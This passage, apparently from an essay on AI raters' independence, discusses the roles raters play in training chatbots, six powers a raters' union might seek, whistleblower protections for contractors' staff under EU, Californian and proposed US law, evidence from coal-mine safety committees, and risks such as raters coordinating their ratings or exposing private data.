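In the first role, raters extend the judgement of the model's designers to cases that the designers have no time to consider. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If the designers disagree with a rater in this role, they have no reason to defer to the rater.

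A rater who likes jokes should still choose the formal answer if the company wants a formal tone. Independence here means being free to point out that two instructions conflict, or that nobody can follow them in the time allowed, but not to replace the company's taste with one's own.

In the second role, raters provide evidence, so their disagreement gives the company a reason to change its mind. The evidence can be about a fact, such as the right dose of a drug, or about public opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. Anthropic's researchers came close to this in 2022, when they let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter workers by how often they agreed.

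Raters who give evidence about facts need to be free to contradict the company's answer key. Companies often test raters with questions they have already answered, and if the key is wrong, careful raters lose marks for correct answers. When raters give evidence about opinion, independence depends more on the group as a whole than on any one member. The company has to recruit a suitable mix of people and must not remove those who disagree with the majority, since their disagreement is part of what it wants to measure.

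In the third role, raters have authority of their own, so their decision gives the company a reason to act even if it thinks they are wrong. Coyne compares this kind of group to a "mini-legislature" and thinks it suits questions such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. The group must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the designers must agree to accept its decisions. Such a group is independent if the company can't coach its members or replace them because of how they vote.

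A raters' union would not meet the first of these conditions, because the public has not chosen it to decide what chatbots should say, even though its members can authorise it to negotiate their pay. The case for protecting raters' independence is therefore strongest when they give evidence, especially about facts that someone else can check.

Coyne also warns that a company can claim to rely on independent judgements while it selects and corrects raters until they agree with it. Some of the responsibility for a harmful answer then seems to move from the company to the raters. Organised raters could expose this more easily than most outsiders, because they know how the company tested them and what happened when they disagreed.

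### Six powers that raters could ask for

Raters can only act as a check if they can do something with what they notice. The table lists six powers that might help.

| Power | Who would have to agree | Do any data workers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a task | The contractor or platform, and the client if work arrives late | Some can skip tasks, often at the risk of losing work |
| Disclosing a danger | Lawmakers, or companies that promise not to retaliate | Mainly in the EU, if the danger involves a breach of law |
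| Bargaining over guidelines | The client | Apparently none |
| A joint safety committee | The employer, and the client if the committee deals with models | Accenture's Google team has a committee on software tools, but apparently nobody has one on model safety |
| Publishing dissent | The client, which would have to relax its confidentiality rules | Apparently none |
| Access to an outside auditor | The client and contractor, or lawmakers | Apparently none has a guaranteed right |

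One rater's refusal rarely protects users, because the platform can give the task to someone else. Raters who refuse together could hold up a project until the client answers a question about it. But American law mainly protects employees who act together over their own working conditions. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board refused to protect nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had acted for the residents and not for themselves. Raters are therefore better protected when they protest that short deadlines reduce their pay than when they protest that the deadlines endanger users.

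A union could, for example, ask the client for a written answer within five working days whenever a rater reports that a guideline is dangerous or unclear. OpenAI's researchers did something similar for InstructGPT by answering questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, whereas Appen's raters had only a comment box. A client is unlikely to let a union write the guidelines, and in the extension role there would be little reason to. The client would keep the final decision but could not later claim that nobody had warned it.

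A safety committee needs information and some power to act on it. Works councils have rights to information about employees but no say over user safety, and the elected committees in the global moderators' protocols would deal with workers' health rather than user safety. A committee on model safety could review raters' complaints alongside the client's own accuracy tests. Clients would almost certainly refuse to let it block the release of a model, but they might let it pause one rating project for two days while someone senior replies.

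When a company publishes the safety tests for a new model, raters could add their own statement, as judges who disagree with a ruling publish a dissent. The company could have two weeks to remove personal data and security details, but not criticism. Unions have so far accepted terms that constrain their own public criticism. UNI's agreement with Teleperformance required the union to warn the company before publishing damaging information about employment issues.

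An outside auditor could compare raters' reports with test results and internal records that raters can't see. The Great American AI Act would create such auditors in the United States. Two members of Congress released a draft for comment on 4 June 2026, before its formal introduction, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

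The draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed auditor twice a year and give it access to records, systems and personnel. The auditor would also assess how the developer ensures that its contractors comply. It is unclear whether "personnel" would include raters employed by a contractor. The audits would focus on catastrophic risks, so they might miss a careless guideline on blood pressure drugs. The audit requirement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

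### Whether whistleblower law covers contractors' staff

A union can negotiate protection for people who disclose a danger, but the law can protect them without the company's consent. European Union law gives data workers the most protection. California's AI law largely excludes them, and the proposals in the US Congress would protect them from retaliation by their contractor but probably not by its client, the AI company.

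| Law | Does it cover contractors' staff? | Does it cover retaliation by the client? | Does it protect disclosure to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes, including freelancers | Yes, in principle | Only in certain circumstances |
| California's SB 53 | No, although general state law may help employees | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | Yes, including freelancers | Probably not | No |

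Since August 2026 the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive protects workers at contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It also protects the whistleblower's employer from retaliation, such as a client cancelling the firm's contract. This addresses one of data workers' main fears, that a single disclosure will cost all their colleagues their jobs.

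Under the directive, a confidentiality agreement can't take these rights away. Whistleblowers are not liable for breaking one if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Normally they must first report to their employer or an authority. They can go to the press if nobody takes appropriate action in time, or straight away if, for instance, they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

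The directive protects raters only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the law, and giving them three minutes for a difficult question is generally legal. An annotator in Nairobi could report a European breach to a European authority, but would find it very hard to enforce the directive's protection against an employer in Kenya.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some employees of leading AI developers who report dangers, even when nobody has broken the law. FindLaw's text of the law describes them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report a specific danger to the public only if it results from a catastrophic risk. This is a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

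*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, describes the exclusion of contractors as a serious gap, because AI companies often use them for adversarial testing and safety evaluations. A rater employed by a Californian outsourcing firm may still have some protection, because the state's general whistleblower law covers employees who report breaches of the law to the authorities, including breaches of SB 53. Freelancers would first have to show that they are really employees. The state's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, although workers can also sue for damages.

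The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who tell Congress, a regulator or a manager about a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Workers who lost their jobs for reporting could get them back, with double back pay. In June 2026 the bill's main sponsors proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and the Great American AI Act has a similar section. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

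The Senate bill defines an employer as whoever pays the worker. GlobalLogic's raters could therefore use it against GlobalLogic, and Outlier's freelancers against Scale, but neither group could use it against Google, which doesn't pay them. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the bill, identifies the same gap for researchers at outside organisations that test models. It recommends applying the ban on retaliation to any company that can influence a person's work through a written contract, a change that would also help raters.

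They compare the problem to Lawson v. FMR, the 2014 case in which the Supreme Court extended protection for reporting fraud to employees of a public company's contractors. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the whistleblowers had sued the contractors that employed them, so the ruling doesn't settle what happens when a client retaliates.

Gitau and colleagues also propose that courts should presume retaliation if a company punishes a whistleblower within 90 days. Meta ended its contract with Sama within seven weeks of the smart-glasses story. If American law had included both changes and covered the annotators, Meta would have had to give evidence that it ended the contract for another reason. But the annotators would also have needed to go to a regulator or Congress, because the bill does not protect people who talk to journalists.

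Stackhouse wrote to Congress, a channel that the bill would protect. Google could still have argued that it had responded appropriately to any danger, since it had other ways to check Bard's accuracy. For this reason, Gitau and colleagues want to remove the words about an appropriate response.

The bill would stop contracts from waiving a whistleblower's rights, but companies could still use non-disclosure agreements that frighten people into silence. A rater who has read the agreement but never heard of the law will probably say nothing. American financial regulators already ban companies from using such agreements to impede whistleblowers, and Gitau and colleagues recommend a similar rule for AI. Until such a rule exists, a union could at least tell its members which disclosures their contracts can't legally prevent.

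### What safety committees did in coal mines

Coal mining offers some evidence that a union with real powers can make dangerous work safer. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) compared injuries at more than 2,600 underground mines in the United States between 1993 and 2010, accounting for differences such as a mine's size, age, location and productivity.

Unionised mines had about 23% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations, and about 65% fewer deaths. Both estimates are uncertain, with plausible ranges of 14 to 32% for injuries and 29 to 83% for deaths, which were rare.

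The miners' union had safety committees at individual mines. These committees carried out their own inspections, trained miners and accompanied government inspectors. In extreme cases they could close a dangerous section of the mine, a power the union had won through collective bargaining.

Reports of less visible injuries, such as strains, were about 35% more common at unionised mines. Morantz suspects the difference lies in reporting, since miners without a union may be afraid to report injuries that are hard to prove. If raters gained similar protection, the number of reported problems might rise even as the models got safer. A company that judged the arrangement by the number of complaints would then wrongly conclude that it was failing.

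The study can't prove that the unions caused the improvement. Their members were older and may have had more experience, and Morantz had no data on either for individual mines. But most researchers think dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would make unions look less effective than they are. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s had found no safety benefit. Strikes were common for much of that period, and the union may have needed time to learn how to use its committees.

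The benefit was also concentrated in larger mines. In the largest quarter of mines, traumatic injuries were about 30% less common with a union, but there was no clear reduction in the smaller half. Morantz suggests that unions at small mines may struggle to keep a committee active. Scattered freelancers would probably have the same problem.

Miners also had advantages that raters lack. They could see a weak roof for themselves, and it threatened their own lives, whereas a bad medical answer harms a user the rater will never meet. The owner could not move the coal to another country after a complaint. Federal inspectors visited the mines and could enforce safety law, so the committees did not have to persuade the company on their own.

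### Jobs, politics and private data

Raters have an interest in concluding that AI can't replace them. Berlin's TikTok moderators, for example, warned about user safety while they were fighting for severance pay. This is a good reason to be sceptical of a union's general claims about automation. The raters' interest matters much less when they produce evidence that others can check, such as a guideline or an AI's wrong answer. Companies have the opposite interest, and they too publish figures that suit them. An auditor could have both sides assess the same random sample of answers. The union could also negotiate severance pay that doesn't depend on the result, so that members would have less to lose from an honest test.

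Raters don't represent the public either, since most are young and many have degrees. That matters if they are supposed to show what the public finds offensive, but not if they are checking whether a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a drug. For questions of value, a representative panel could choose the principles, as in the Collective Constitutional AI experiments that Coyne discusses. Raters could then report whether the company follows those principles, and they wouldn't need to claim any right to choose them.

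More seriously, organised raters might secretly push a model towards their own politics. Sum and colleagues cite research in which involvement in social and ethical activism strongly predicted whether technology workers took part in labour organising. Google employees have petitioned against Project Maven, a military AI contract. Raters with similar views could agree to mark down any answer that defended such work.

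Companies could detect a large effort by raters to coordinate their ratings. Suppose a client sends the same comparisons to two groups of raters and collects 1,000 independent judgements from each. If one group prefers the critical answer 60% of the time and the other 50%, the gap is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The client still could not tell from the numbers whether the first group had conspired or honestly disagreed. A union that wants people to trust its evidence should forbid members to coordinate ratings, because one proven case would discredit all its members. Members who can publish their dissent also have less reason to express it covertly through their ratings.

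Disclosure can harm the people whose data raters see. The moderators and annotators who sued Meta in August 2026 included links to some of the disturbing material in their claim. A court can restrict access to such evidence, but a newspaper or a union's chat group can't protect it in the same way. Raters can usually describe a problem without copying the file, and a regulator can then demand the original from the company. Instructions for making a weapon need even more care, because publishing them to prove that a model produced them would also make them available to people who might use them.

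The hardest problem is that raters depend on the AI company they would be checking, which can end the contract if they disclose something. Agreements that bind the AI company would help, as would laws like the EU's that cover retaliation against a contractor.

A union with members at several contractors could also hide where a report came from. If raters at five of Google's contractors receive the same guideline, the union can publish its objection without revealing which contractor's staff complained. Google would have to cancel all five contracts to be sure of punishing those who did. This works for problems in shared guidelines but not for something like the smart-glasses footage, which Meta could easily trace to Sama.

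### Raters beside researchers, evaluators and regulators

The other people who check AI companies have problems with independence too. Staff researchers know the most, because they can examine the model and often see test results before anyone outside, but they can lose a lot by criticising their employer. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, which later backed down.

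Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

Outside evaluators can run difficult tests that ordinary raters could not design, but they often need the developer's permission to test a model before release. Under the Great American AI Act, developers would hire their own auditors, who would need a licence and could not have conflicts of interest. A raters' union gets its money from members' dues, so the AI company can't threaten its budget directly, though it can shrink the union by cutting members' jobs.

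Regulators are the most independent of these groups and can often force a company to hand over documents, but they struggle to know what to ask for. Raters could tell them which guideline to request, which project had the most skipped tasks or which contractor received private footage. Britain's data protection regulator questioned Meta about its smart glasses within days of the annotators' account appearing in the press.
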